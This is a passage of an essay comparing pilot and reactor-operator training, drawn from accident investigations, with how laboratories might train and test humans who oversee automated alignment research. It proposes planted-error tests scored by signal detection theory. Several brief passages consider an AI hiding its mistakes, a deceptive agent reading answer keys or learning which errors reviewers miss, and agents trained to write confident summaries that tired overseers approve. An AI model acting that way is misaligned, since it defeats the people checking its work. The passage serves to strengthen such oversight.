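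These gaps don't fully explain the captain's response. The NTSB concluded that the correct response should have been automatic, but that his actions were inconsistent with his training and suggested startle and confusion. He had also failed several flight checks during his career.

Less than five weeks after the crash, another Colgan crew lost track of the same switch and got the same warning near Burlington, Vermont. The captain pushed the nose down, applied full power and recovered. She flew the same type of aircraft for the same airline, so the old training could evidently be enough. But her task was probably easier, because she was already flying by hand in good visibility and Colgan had sent its pilots a bulletin about the switch after the accident.

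Pulling against the stick pusher may also have been a common mistake. Colgan did not require instructors to demonstrate the device in the simulator, but one did, and he estimated from memory that about 75 percent of pilots tried to override it. If his estimate is even roughly right, many pilots who had passed their checks would have done the same as the captain.

Later that year, on 1 June, Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected while the captain was resting. The two copilots noticed the loss of airspeed readings but did not begin the procedure for it. The pilot flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed and then stalled. The crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft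 hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

The French accident investigation authority, the BEA (2012), included a lack of high-altitude training among the factors in the accident. The copilots had not practised, at that height, either flying by hand or the procedure for unreliable airspeed. An airliner has a narrower range of safe speeds in thin air and responds differently to the controls, so practice near the ground is a poor substitute.

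The BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) also criticises training with scenarios that crews knew in advance. Such exercises could not show pilots how startling the alarms would be, or how the pilots might move the controls by reflex. The BEA recommended adding surprise to training and making simulators reproduce abnormal situations more faithfully. It found that official inspections of the airline had not revealed the copilots' weakness in manual flying.

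The Colgan and Air France crews both had trouble recognising the problem, which their training had not required them to do. This fits the simulator study by Casner, Geven and Williams, in which airline pilots did much worse when familiar emergencies came unexpectedly.

### A harmful habit from upset training

On 12 November 2001, American Airlines flight 587, an Airbus A300, took off from New York behind a Boeing 747 and flew into its wake, the swirling air behind its wings. The first officer, who was flying, pushed the rudder pedals hard to one side and then the other several times in a few seconds. The resulting forces broke off the tail fin. All 260 people on board and five on the ground died.

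The wake had not seriously threatened the aircraft. The NTSB concluded in 2004 that the first officer's rudder movements were unnecessary and excessive, and that the aircraft would have steadied itself if he had stopped making them.

American's training may have encouraged this response. In the airline's upset-recovery programme, pilots practised encountering the wake of a large aircraft. The simulator rolled to an extreme bank and, for part of the roll, did not respond normally to the pilot's controls. A pilot could learn from this that a wake would roll a large airliner onto its side and that ordinary control movements would not stop it.

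The NTSB found that the exercise could have made the first officer overestimate the danger and associate wakes with aggressive recoveries. It named parts of the training programme and the design of the A300's rudder controls as contributing factors. The controls needed only a small, light pedal movement at high speed.

In 1997 Airbus, Boeing and the FAA wrote to American with concerns about the programme, including its emphasis on the rudder. A captain remembered the first officer using the rudder aggressively in a wake encounter several years before the accident. When the captain questioned him, he said the training programme had taught him to do so.

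That conversation is unusually direct evidence, because accident investigators rarely know why a pilot thought an action was right. But it is one captain's recollection, and thousands of American's pilots took the same training without breaking an aircraft. The first officer may have been prone to overreact to wakes even without the training. The NTSB had good grounds to say that the exercise could have contributed to the accident, but not that it was the only cause.

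Colgan's winter training carried a similar risk, though not from a simulator. Pilots watched a NASA video about tail stalls caused by ice. To recover from a tail stall, pilots must pull back and reduce the flaps, whereas in an ordinary wing stall they must push forward. Colgan's aircraft was not susceptible to tail stalls. The NTSB thought it unlikely that the captain of flight 3407 was attempting a tail-stall recovery, but said the first officer, who had seen the video less than a month earlier, might have raised the flaps for that reason.

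Any laboratory that invents faults for its overseers to find also risks this kind of negative transfer. If every suspicious result in training turned out to be deliberate deception, for instance, reviewers might later overlook ordinary bugs.

### Nuclear equipment that operators had not used

At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, operators suddenly depended on a cooling system they hardly knew. Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, which could cool the reactor without pumps. Steam from the reactor flowed through pipes in two water tanks, condensed, and ran back into the reactor by gravity. The system needed electricity only to open and close its valves.

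After the earthquake of 11 March 2011, the isolation condenser started automatically. It cooled the reactor faster than the plant's rules allowed, so the operators stopped it and then turned it on and off to control the rate. It was off when the tsunami flooded the plant and cut the power. The power loss turned off the lights that showed the valves' positions and triggered a safety circuit that closed some of the valves.

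Many of the people managing the emergency nonetheless believed for hours that the condenser was cooling the reactor. The Japanese government's investigation committee criticised this misjudgement in its interim report of December 2011. It found that the operators on duty had never before run the condenser in a real event, and that neither they nor the managers understood its behaviour well enough. Staff who looked for steam from the condenser saw a little, but did not know how much a working condenser would produce.

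More practice might not have saved the reactor. Without power, operators could not open all the valves from the control room, and some valves were in places nobody could reach. Practice would probably have been more useful for recognising that the condenser had stopped, so that people could start looking earlier for another way to cool the reactor. The committee's criticism is therefore a good reason to practise with standby equipment and learn how it looks and sounds when it fails.

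A fire at the H.B. Robinson plant in South Carolina on 28 March 2010 caused far less harm. An electrical cable failed, a breaker did not isolate the fault, and the reactor shut down. The crew were slow to notice that the seals on the reactor's coolant pumps were losing their cooling. If these seals fail, reactor water can leak out. About four hours later, operators tried to restore part of the electrical system before isolating the original fault, and started a second fire.

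An NRC special inspection team criticised the crew's supervision, monitoring and use of procedures, and the NRC also found weaknesses in the plant's operator training. Unlike the isolation condenser, much of the equipment involved was in ordinary use. The crew's main difficulty was keeping track of several connected problems at once. They were licensed operators in a requalification programme, so the event shows that passing the required tests does not guarantee good performance in a complicated emergency.

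### Why accidents are a biased sample

Investigators study failures far more closely than successes, which makes training look less effective than it is. Suppose untrained crews would mishandle 10 percent of a certain kind of emergency and trained crews 1 percent. In 1,000 such emergencies, trained crews would have ten accidents, and training would have prevented another 90. Someone who reads the accident reports would learn only about the ten failures.

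Before Flight 447 lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising, other Airbus A330 and A340 crews had faced the same problem and continued safely. A fair estimate of how well pilots handled it would have to include those flights.

Even events that leave physical evidence often go unrecorded. In 2005, researchers at the US Department of Agriculture compared the FAA's database of wildlife strikes with records kept by three airlines and three airports. According to the NTSB, only about 21 percent of the known strikes were in the database. The database still recorded 108 turbine-powered civil aircraft with bird damage to two engines from 1990 to 2008. Most of those aircraft probably had much less damage than flight 1549, and hardly anyone outside aviation has heard of these events.

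When a pilot notices and corrects a colleague's wrong altitude setting, the error may leave no evidence, unlike a bird strike, which leaves a dent. Crews report some events, but the BEA found that these reports do not always reveal how serious the event was or include the information an investigator would need.

Investigators also know the outcome, which makes a good decision look more obvious than it was. After flight 1549, pilots in a simulator turned towards an airport as soon as the engines failed, and 8 of 15 usable attempts succeeded. But these pilots already knew what had happened and what they were going to do. Investigators ran one attempt with a 35-second delay for recognising the problem and making a decision, and it failed. Without that test, people might have concluded that the captain should have turned back.

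The effect of new training after an accident is also hard to measure, because airlines usually change other things at the same time. By 11 June 2009, ten days after the crash of flight 447, Air France had replaced all the older airspeed probes on its A330s and A340s. In August it replaced two of the three probes on each aircraft again, with ones from another manufacturer. That summer it also gave pilots an extra simulator session on unreliable airspeed, which included flying at high altitude. If its crews later had fewer serious problems with airspeed, the new probes might be the main reason.

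Colgan likewise changed its stall exercises and added a demonstration of the stick pusher. But it also set minimum speeds for the approach and required both pilots to check the switch that had triggered the early warning. The two procedural changes made unexpected stall warnings less likely, so a better safety record would not prove that pilots had become better at recovering from them.

### Attempts to count successes

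In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), Holbrook and colleagues at NASA made a rough attempt to include successes. Observations of ordinary flights suggested that pilots dealt with an aircraft malfunction on about 20 percent of them. Airlines worldwide made about 244 million jet flights from 2007 to 2016, so pilots would have managed roughly 49 million malfunctions. There were 388 accidents in the same period. If human error contributed to 80 percent of them, pilots managed about 157,000 malfunctions for every accident involving human error.

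The calculation helps correct the idea that people are mainly a source of accidents, but it doesn't measure the effect of simulator training. Most malfunctions are minor, and a pilot who follows a short checklist for a broken sensor is not averting a crash. The calculation also combines malfunctions with accidents of every kind, including those with no malfunction. It cannot separate what pilots learned in the simulator from what they learned on the job.

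The analysis behind evidence-based training came closer to connecting training with real flights. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, combined accident and incident reports, recorded flight data, observations of ordinary flights and training results. Analysts looked for problems that appeared in several of these sources and judged which ones training could help with.

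But the analysis did not follow individual pilots from their simulator grades to how they later handled emergencies. Judging that better training could have prevented an accident also relies on hindsight, and it leaves out the accidents that existing training had already prevented.

To measure that effect, researchers would need to know how often crews met each kind of emergency, what training they had received and how well they coped. They would also need a comparison group, but all airline pilots and licensed reactor operators in the United States must have recurrent training, so there is no similar group without it. Researchers could compare pilots whose airlines train them at different intervals or with different exercises, but because serious emergencies are so rare, they would probably have to study how pilots handled smaller problems.

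No credible figure exists for the share of accidents that simulator training prevents, but the evidence for some specific lessons, such as those on stalls, is much stronger. The NTSB described three other accidents between 1996 and 2005 in which crews failed to recover properly from a stall, so the Colgan captain's failure was not an isolated case. The usual training exercises included neither a full stall nor surprise, and experiments have since shown that surprise makes pilots perform much worse. Regulators had good reason to require full-stall training without waiting for an estimate of how many lives it would save.

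The case against misleading exercises relies more heavily on Flight 587, but an airline loses little by removing a false control response from its simulator. Practice with standby equipment is harder to justify from Fukushima alone, because even practiced operators might have been too late to save the reactor. Still, practice is a small burden compared with discovering during an emergency that nobody can tell whether the equipment is running.

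## Which features carry over to overseers of automated alignment research

Most of the faults that pilots and reactor operators rehearse have documented signs and correct responses, but most of the mistakes an AI agent could make in alignment research do not. A laboratory therefore has to ask why each part of an airline's training programme works, and whether that reason still applies, before copying it.

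### How the jobs differ

| | Pilot or reactor operator | Overseer |
|---|---|---|
| System | An aircraft type or plant that changes little for years | Models that developers replace every few months |
| Failures | Mostly known | Often of a kind nobody has catalogued |
| Right response | Usually agreed in advance | Often in dispute |
| Time to act | Seconds to hours | Usually days |

The most awkward difference is that the right answers in research can be disputed, and a test needs answers that people accept. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, twice had two separate committees judge the same papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A laboratory that failed an overseer for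 disagreeing with one such committee would often be punishing a reasonable opinion. Laboratories can still grade narrower judgements, such as whether test data leaked into the training set.

The longer deadline makes the overseer's job easier. A pilot whose engine fails on takeoff has to act at once, but an overseer who doubts a result can usually hold it back, rerun it or ask a colleague. Gan and Gan point out that an organisation that can safely delay its decisions may need to keep little or no human skill in reserve for when its automated checker fails. Overseers therefore have little use for the fast, automatic responses that pilots drill, except perhaps to shut down an agent while it is doing damage.

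An AI system might also hide its mistakes, which a stuck valve cannot do.

### Evidence that expert judgement is at stake

In the simulator study by Casner and colleagues, airline pilots had retained their hand-flying skills better than their navigation skills. Overseers need little manual skill, so the relevant question is whether expert judgement suffers when a machine does most of the work.

The closest evidence is a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in which the rate at which doctors detected adenomas without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent after their centres introduced it. The researchers compared procedures that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI, 795 in the three months before the introduction and 648 in the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the 95 percent interval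 for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and a link with AI use remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. But the study was observational, so other factors, such as the time of year, could explain some of the fall. The review found no other direct evidence of lost skill.

A later Norwegian trial suggests otherwise. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 percent before AI and 27.2 percent afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, but the rise almost disappeared once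 the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using the AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have come to rely on the AI, because it had not helped them find more polyps. The Norwegian trial was also fairly small, and its results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of roughly five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one.

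A laboratory should therefore measure how well people find errors without their automated checker during a period when they normally use it every day. A test after a month without the checker might miss the problem.

Overseers also have to learn new tools and methods as the models change, and AI help can interfere with learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with a Python library they had never used. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The assisted group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work. The gap was widest on debugging questions, and the assisted group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

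Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Programmers who handed over the coding or debugging averaged less than 40 percent, while those who asked for explanations or asked only about concepts averaged at least 65 percent. But each of these groups had two to seven members, and people chose their own way of working, so the higher scorers may have learned more because they were more curious. The experiment also lasted about an hour and tested the learning of a new skill, so it can't show whether experts lose skills they already have.

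*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) illustrates how easy it is to overstate such evidence. Students score much higher on assignments where they can use AI than on supervised exams without it, but the exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so the gap doesn't prove that AI harmed their learning.

Fading judgement would matter less if AI systems could already judge research as well as experts. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors graded the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One author complained that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no signal could work. Agents running on the same model beat experienced researchers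 in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, where benchmarks scored every attempt.

AI reviewers had found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. But the reviewers listed the worst ones, such as a reliance on hand-picked examples, alongside many minor ones, and the agents added caveats when they should have started again. The experts knew which faults were fatal, and a laboratory has good reason to preserve that judgement.

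This is early evidence from only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways when run on one of the papers, but newer models might do better.

### What to train, for how long and how often

A nuclear plant bases its training on an analysis of what its operators have to do, and a laboratory should do the same, because "overseer" covers several jobs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who correct or stop single outputs in real time, people who look for patterns across many tasks and may redesign the system, and people who enforce legal or contractual duties. An overseer who reads flagged transcripts needs practice at spotting bad ones, while one who decides whether the automated monitors still work needs practice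 with statistics on thousands of transcripts.

One of these jobs can be short of people even when the total headcount looks sufficient. Gan and Gan report that ICLR, another machine-learning conference, more than doubled its list of reviewers between 2024 and 2025, while submissions rose by 60 percent. The number of area chairs, who weigh conflicting reviews and help reach decisions, rose by only 32 percent. Job analysis carries over only if the laboratory repeats it whenever agents take over another part of the work.

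Protected training time carries over too, though the two professions set aside very different amounts. American nuclear plants commonly rotate five or six operating crews and keep one in training, so operators spend about 17 to 20 percent of their working time in training, though this is an industry custom and varies by plant. For an airline captain on the standard US schedule, 24 hours of ground training and two simulator sessions of about six and a half hours each, including briefings, take up roughly 2 percent of an 1,800-hour working year.

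Overseers probably need more simulator training than pilots but less than reactor operators. They practise some of their skills on the job every day, unlike an operator preparing for a broken steam pipe, but the AI systems they oversee change more often than a pilot's aircraft. Five to ten percent of working time, or one day every two to four weeks, seems a reasonable start, and test results could then move it up or down. Managers who need the overseers elsewhere must not be able to cancel the training, which they will most want to do when unchecked work is piling up.

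Fixed training intervals carry over only in part. Regular sessions guard against skills fading through disuse, but an overseer's knowledge can also go out of date when a new model arrives with different weaknesses. Before their experiment, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation and policy. Nine of the 11 who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents resolved all but one of the technical problems they met. If specialists can be this wrong about what is difficult for current models, overseers need a session with each major new model as well as one every few months.

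### Real work, unaided drills and varied scenarios

A minimum amount of real work is worth copying only if it counts actual checking. The pilots' rule counts landings, however the pilots fly the approach, and the operators' rule counts hours on shift, however quiet the shift is. Under a similar rule, an overseer could meet the minimum by approving hundreds of results without examining any of them. A better minimum would count complete checks, such as tracing a claim back through the code to the raw data. Gan and Gan would set the minimum based on how much practice people need to reach a chosen detection rate.

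Nuclear operators who have missed too many shifts must work under a colleague's direction before resuming normal duty, and this rule fits overseers well. An overseer back from three months' leave may find that the models, the monitors and the usual mistakes have changed, so a supervised return would help even if their skill had not faded.

The case for unaided drills is stronger than the case for most other features. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because watching agents work deprives people of the practice they need to judge that work. They recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that organisations rotate staff between assisted and unassisted versions of the task. Their position paper collects remedies from other fields, which they have not tested together on overseers.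 But their reasoning is the same as Bainbridge's, and the Polish colonoscopy results at least suggest that experts' unaided work can suffer.

Overseers have to do the drills without AI, and telling them not to use it is not enough. In an early trial of their experiment, Shen and Tamkin found that 35 percent of the group without an assistant used AI, and about 25 percent still did after explicit warnings. These were online workers with little at stake, but busy overseers would feel the same temptation. A laboratory could hold the drills in a room with computers without access to AI tools.

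Varied scenarios suit a job in which many errors are new, but they may not prepare overseers for every kind of error. In the experiment by Landman and colleagues, pilots who practised with varied faults coped much better with a new combination of those faults, but showed no clear advantage with an unrelated problem. Similarly, an overseer who has seen ten kinds of statistical mistake may be good at finding an eleventh, yet fail to notice when an agent gives up on a promising idea too early. The exercises therefore need to cover errors of judgement as well as errors in code, and to include sound work so that overseers do not learn to find fault with everything.

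### Teams, debriefs and realistic exercises

Cockpit and control-room crews share one set of instruments and one problem, while two overseers may spend the day reading different transcripts. Much of team training would therefore not help them, but it is useful where work passes from one person to another. Suppose a reviewer finds evidence on a Friday evening that an agent has corrupted a week of results. Someone has to decide whether to stop the run, and someone has to tell the teams that used the results and find out how far the problem has spread. A laboratory can rehearse this in an afternoon, provided that the participants are the people who would respond to a real incident, unlike the special crews that nuclear plants once formed for the NRC's exam.

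Debriefs carry over almost unchanged and need few resources. They may be even more useful in research than in aviation, because experts who disagree about the answer can still learn from comparing how they reached it. This works best if each overseer writes down a judgement before the discussion. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a similar step in daily work, in which people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation so that it does not sway them.

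Research also gives slower feedback than flying. A pilot knows within seconds whether a landing was good, but an overseer may approve a flawed result and hear nothing more about it. Debriefs should therefore also cover old decisions. Every few months, a team could review the results it accepted half a year earlier that have since failed to hold up.

Continually checking the exercises against reality is essential, and it is probably the most expensive feature to maintain. A nuclear plant can compare its simulator with recordings from its reactor, which changes slowly. A laboratory can easily build realistic exercises from exact copies of its agents' past work, but a new model can make those exercises obsolete. Overseers who keep practising on an older model's mistakes may learn to look in the wrong places.

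After each major model release, the laboratory would have to compare the errors in its exercises with those people are finding in current work, then drop the ones that no longer occur and add new ones. Outside studies can supply some of the new ones. Kirgis and colleagues published the agent's records from one of their two projects, which show it abandoning ideas after small, weak experiments. The exercises will still lack errors that nobody has noticed, as the simulators of the 1970s did.

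### Examiners who can remove someone from duty

Independent examiners are the hardest feature to reproduce. Thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft type, so an airline can find examiners who know the aircraft well and have no personal tie to the pilot. Few people understand a given area of alignment research, and many of them have worked together. The laboratory also needs its overseers, so it might not want to find out that one of them can no longer do the job.

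An examiner's power to remove someone from duty is fair only if the test has settled answers. A laboratory could plant errors in otherwise verified work and test whether overseers find them. An overseer who missed too many would stop approving important results until they had retrained and passed a new test, but could continue other research. Disputed questions, such as whether a line of research is promising, belong in the debrief.

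Outsiders could help keep a laboratory's graders honest, as NRC examiners did when they graded crews alongside the plants' own evaluators. The laboratory could invite researchers from a government institute or a competitor to grade a sample of its tests.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend separating roles so that nobody oversees work whose approval would benefit them. A researcher whose next paper depends on an agent's result shouldn't approve that result. They warn that records of how people review are a form of workplace surveillance, which managers might use for other purposes. Overseers who expect a missed error to affect their pay have a reason to flag everything, so the examiner has to count false alarms as well as misses.

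### Objections to the comparison

Perhaps people can keep their research judgement only by doing research. That judgement comes from spending months on ideas that fail and learning to recognise failure sooner, which an afternoon exercise with a known answer can't provide. The graders in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could judge the agents' work so well because they had spent months on the same questions. On this view, if a laboratory replaces research with exercises, its overseers will be able to find a sign error in a paper but won't notice when the whole paper is worthless.

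Gan and Gan reply that people can stay good at checking work without continuing to do every task that taught them how. They cite a 2011 meta-analysis in which simulation with deliberate practice beat traditional clinical training for specific medical skills. The restriction to specific skills is important here because choosing a research direction, unlike placing a catheter, has no correct method.

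The objection is therefore partly right. Exercises can probably preserve the ability to detect particular kinds of error, but to preserve broader judgement the laboratory has to leave some real research to people. An overseer could spend part of each year researching a question by hand while an agent works on it separately, then grade the agent's work, as the authors did for Kirgis and colleagues. This is slow, but the overseer's own research would still be useful.

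Another objection is that human checking may soon add nothing. Agents already beat experienced researchers at fixing faults that a benchmark can measure, and AI reviewers already find many of the flaws that experts find. Once these reviewers also learn to rank those flaws, a person who overrules them will usually be wrong, so even overseers with years of training would make decisions worse.

For some kinds of error, a checker may well make it unnecessary to train people, and a laboratory can test whether it does. Gan and Gan propose testing the checker alone, people alone, and people with the checker. If people with the checker find no more errors than the checker alone, at the same rate of false alarms, the laboratory can stop training people on that kind of error.

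It would be premature to assume this for research as a whole. In the Kirgis study, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision. Both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether it would have recognised a good one. Alignment research adds another problem, because the work under review may be part of the evidence for trusting the automated reviewer. If the same model did the research and the review, both may share a blind spot.

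Mitchell and colleagues dispute a related claim, that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They argue that it relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that a common alignment method uses people's ratings of model output, which become less reliable as the raters' judgement declines. They also doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine leaves the user to evaluate a result, while an agent acts and asks for permission. That difference is real, but the Norwegian trial shows that some experts can use an AI aid for months without any measurable loss.

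Training also takes people away from safety work that may be urgent. A laboratory with 12 overseers that adopted the nuclear custom would lose the work of about two of them, and human review already delays other work. AI development would continue, so some safety results might arrive too late for the models they concern.

Time spent in training leaves overseers less time to check work, so training has to raise the share of errors they find enough to make up for the lost hours. Suppose overseers spend a share t of their time in training and find a share p of the errors in the work they check. The number of errors they find is then proportional to (1 − t)p. If t is 10 percent, training has to raise p by a factor of 1/0.9, for instance from 50 to 55.6 percent, to keep that number the same. If t is one sixth, it has to raise p from 50 to 60 percent.

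In the Polish colonoscopy study, the detection rate fell by 21 percent of its original value. If training prevented a loss of that size, overseers would find more errors overall as long as it took less than 21 percent of their time. Nobody has measured how much skill overseers lose or how much of it training would save, which is a reason to start small and measure the effect.

Gan and Gan estimate that, in their model, the organisation with the best checker would pay about 15 percent more than under its cheapest policy to keep enough skill to catch at least half of the errors whenever the checker fails. The other two organisations would pay nothing extra, because they already keep that much skill.

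Neither calculation includes the later effects of a missed error. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train agents partly on whether people approve their work. Tired overseers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so the agents learn to produce more of them, which makes the next round of checking harder. Mitchell and colleagues do not measure this loop, but if it exists, overseers who save time on training now would lose more time later.

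### Who could enforce such a regime

Regulators bar pilots who skip a proficiency check from flying for their airline, but no regulator has similar power over people who approve the results of automated alignment research.

The European Union's AI Act has the most relevant general rules, though its duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But as Gan and Gan point out, the Act does not specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work. It has no equivalent of requalification, the quarterly minimum of shifts or the annual operating test.

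The two articles probably don't apply to automated alignment research inside a laboratory. They cover high-risk uses such as hiring and medical devices, and the Act exempts AI systems built solely for scientific research, as well as research and development before a product reaches the market.

A laboratory could impose the regime on itself, and one has to be the first to do so. But Gan and Gan's model suggests that a self-imposed regime might not last as automated checkers improve. Managers could also drop a voluntary test as soon as its results embarrassed them.

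An industry body like the nuclear companies' INPO might be more durable, because AI developers may also fear that an accident at one company would turn the public against all of them. The body could accredit the developers' training programmes, lend examiners from one company to another, and collect new kinds of error for all of them to use in exercises. But it would need access to work that the companies regard as secret, and they compete more directly than power plants do.

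Outside evaluators could start sooner. An investigation like METR's at Anthropic could test a sample of overseers on unaided detection. METR can publish what it finds, subject to the company's redactions, but it can't take anyone off duty.

A government could act without licensing individual overseers. Developers sometimes write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Gan and Gan recommend that developers who rely on human intervention in a safety case explain in it how they keep reviewers capable, including when an automated monitor is unavailable. A regulator with authority over the developer could refuse to count human review as a safeguard without recent results from tests of unaided reviewers. The developer could still change the exercises with every new model, but would have a strong reason to keep holding them.

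## Exercises and tests for people who check automated research

A regulator that wanted recent evidence of how well reviewers perform unaided would need a way to test them. The most direct test is to plant errors in verified work and see whether reviewers find them, much as a simulator session tests trainees with a failed engine or stuck valve.

### A possible session

The proposed session takes a morning and uses six short research packages from real projects, each containing an agent's write-up, code, results and a sample of its data. Two experts first verify all six packages, and an editor then plants one error in each of three. The overseer does not know how many contain errors.

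Suppose all six packages report attempts to make a model less sycophantic. In one, the editor has put reworded benchmark questions into the training data, so the model's high score partly reflects memory. In another, the write-up compares two training methods with a statistical test that wrongly treats 500 answers from one trained model as if they came from 500 separately trained models, which makes a chance difference look real. In a third, the editor has reversed the sign of a score for which lower is better, so a method that made the model more sycophantic appears to have helped.

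The overseer works alone for three hours, about half an hour per package, on a computer without the automated checker or any AI assistant. They can run the code and search the data, because the session should test their judgement rather than their memory. For each package, they write a verdict, say where any error is, rate their confidence, and state what they would do next. The last answer matters because the value of detecting errors also depends on whether the available interventions work, as Gaube and colleagues point out.

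A verdict counts as a hit only if it identifies the planted error. For example, an overseer who rejects the package with leaked questions because its graphs are unclear does not score a hit. Rejecting a sound package counts as a false alarm. Overseers will occasionally find genuine mistakes that the experts missed, so an independent judge decides whether any unplanted error they report is real. If it is, the laboratory corrects the package and credits the overseer.

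In the debrief, overseers who took the same test compare their verdicts before anyone reveals the answers. They can then review what each checked first, when they began to have doubts, and which quick check would have exposed the leak.

### Keeping the answers secret and the cases current

Nuclear plants lock up their test materials and limit how often they reuse them. A laboratory would have to do the same, and it should also keep the answer key and the reviewers' scores on machines that its AI agents cannot reach. Research agents might read an answer key left in a shared folder, and a later model might be trained on it. A deceptive agent could learn from the scores which errors reviewers tend to miss. The laboratory also needs a register of every altered package, so that nobody builds on a false result.

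Editing can leave traces that give away a planted error, such as a line of code in a different style. To prevent this, the editor could make two versions of each package, one with the error and one with a harmless change of similar size, and give each version to half of the overseers. Having two versions also helps with scoring, because if overseers reject both equally often, they are reacting to something other than the planted error.

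Exercises should present the same kind of error in different forms. In one session, test questions might have been copied into the training data, and in another, the agent might have used test scores to choose a model. Some sessions should contain no errors.

A package is no longer secret once overseers have discussed it in a debrief. As the laboratory replaces errors that its current agents no longer make, it should keep in each test a few older packages that the overseers have not seen, so that results can be compared from year to year.

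### Separating skill from suspicion

An overseer who rejects everything will find every error. Gan and Gan therefore score tests with signal detection theory, a standard method of separating how well people can tell two things apart from how ready they are to raise an alarm. Their measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z is 0 for 50 percent, 1.28 for 90 percent and −1.28 for 10 percent. A d′ of zero means the overseer flags sound packages as often as flawed ones.

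If an overseer finds 60 of 100 planted errors and wrongly flags 10 of 100 sound packages, d′ is 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.53. Finding 90 percent of errors at the same false-alarm rate would take a d′ of about 2.56.

The overseer could also find more errors just by becoming more suspicious. With the same d′ of 1.53, someone who flagged 30 percent of the sound packages would find about 84 percent of the errors. A manager who looked only at the share of errors found would see a big improvement, but the overseer would be no better at telling good research from bad.

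The formula assumes that impressions of how suspicious a package is vary equally for sound and flawed packages. The laboratory can use the confidence ratings to help check this. The score is also slightly lower than it would be under the theory, because rejecting a flawed package counts as a hit only if the reviewer names the right error.

### How large a test has to be

A test of six packages is good practice but says very little about one person's skill. The usual approximation for the variance of d′ is

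H(1 − H) / (n₁φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (n₂φ(z(F))²)

where H is the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of flawed and sound packages, and φ the height of the bell curve. The standard error is the square root of the variance. The table applies the formula to an overseer who finds 60 percent of errors and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound packages. The results for the smallest tests are rough.

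| Flawed packages | Sound packages | Standard error of d′ | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.2 to 2.9 |
| 25 | 25 | 0.43 | 0.7 to 2.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.21 | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.15 | 1.2 to 1.8 |

With ten packages of each kind, the laboratory cannot tell whether this overseer is barely better than guessing or good enough to find 90 percent of errors. With 100 of each, the overseer is clearly below that standard. For a similar case, with 50 percent hits and 5 percent false alarms, Gan and Gan calculate a standard error of about 0.25 with 100 packages of each kind. Raising the number of sound packages to 400 lowers it to 0.16, because when false alarms are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the sound cases. Adding sound packages is therefore a relatively easy way to improve a test, since nobody has to invent errors for them.

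Measuring a loss of skill is harder, because both the earlier and later scores are uncertain. With 100 packages of each kind in both tests, the laboratory has an 80 percent chance of noticing one overseer's decline only if their hit rate falls from 60 to about 28 percent. If it averages the scores of 12 overseers, it can detect a fall from 60 to about 50 percent.

At half an hour each, 200 packages would take 100 hours, more than 5 percent of an 1,800-hour working year. A laboratory could use full packages for practice and much shorter items for measurement, such as a single claim with the code and table behind it. At five minutes each, 200 of these would take about 17 hours, spread over the year. But short items cannot test whether someone would notice that a whole project is based on a bad idea. No laboratory should take an overseer off duty because of one poor result on a test with only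 three planted errors.

### False threats in airport baggage

Airports have long tested their security staff with something like planted errors. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener then gets immediate feedback. In the European Union, many airports require screeners who find too few of these false threats to take extra training and pass a test before they resume screening. The system therefore trains and tests screeners during ordinary work.

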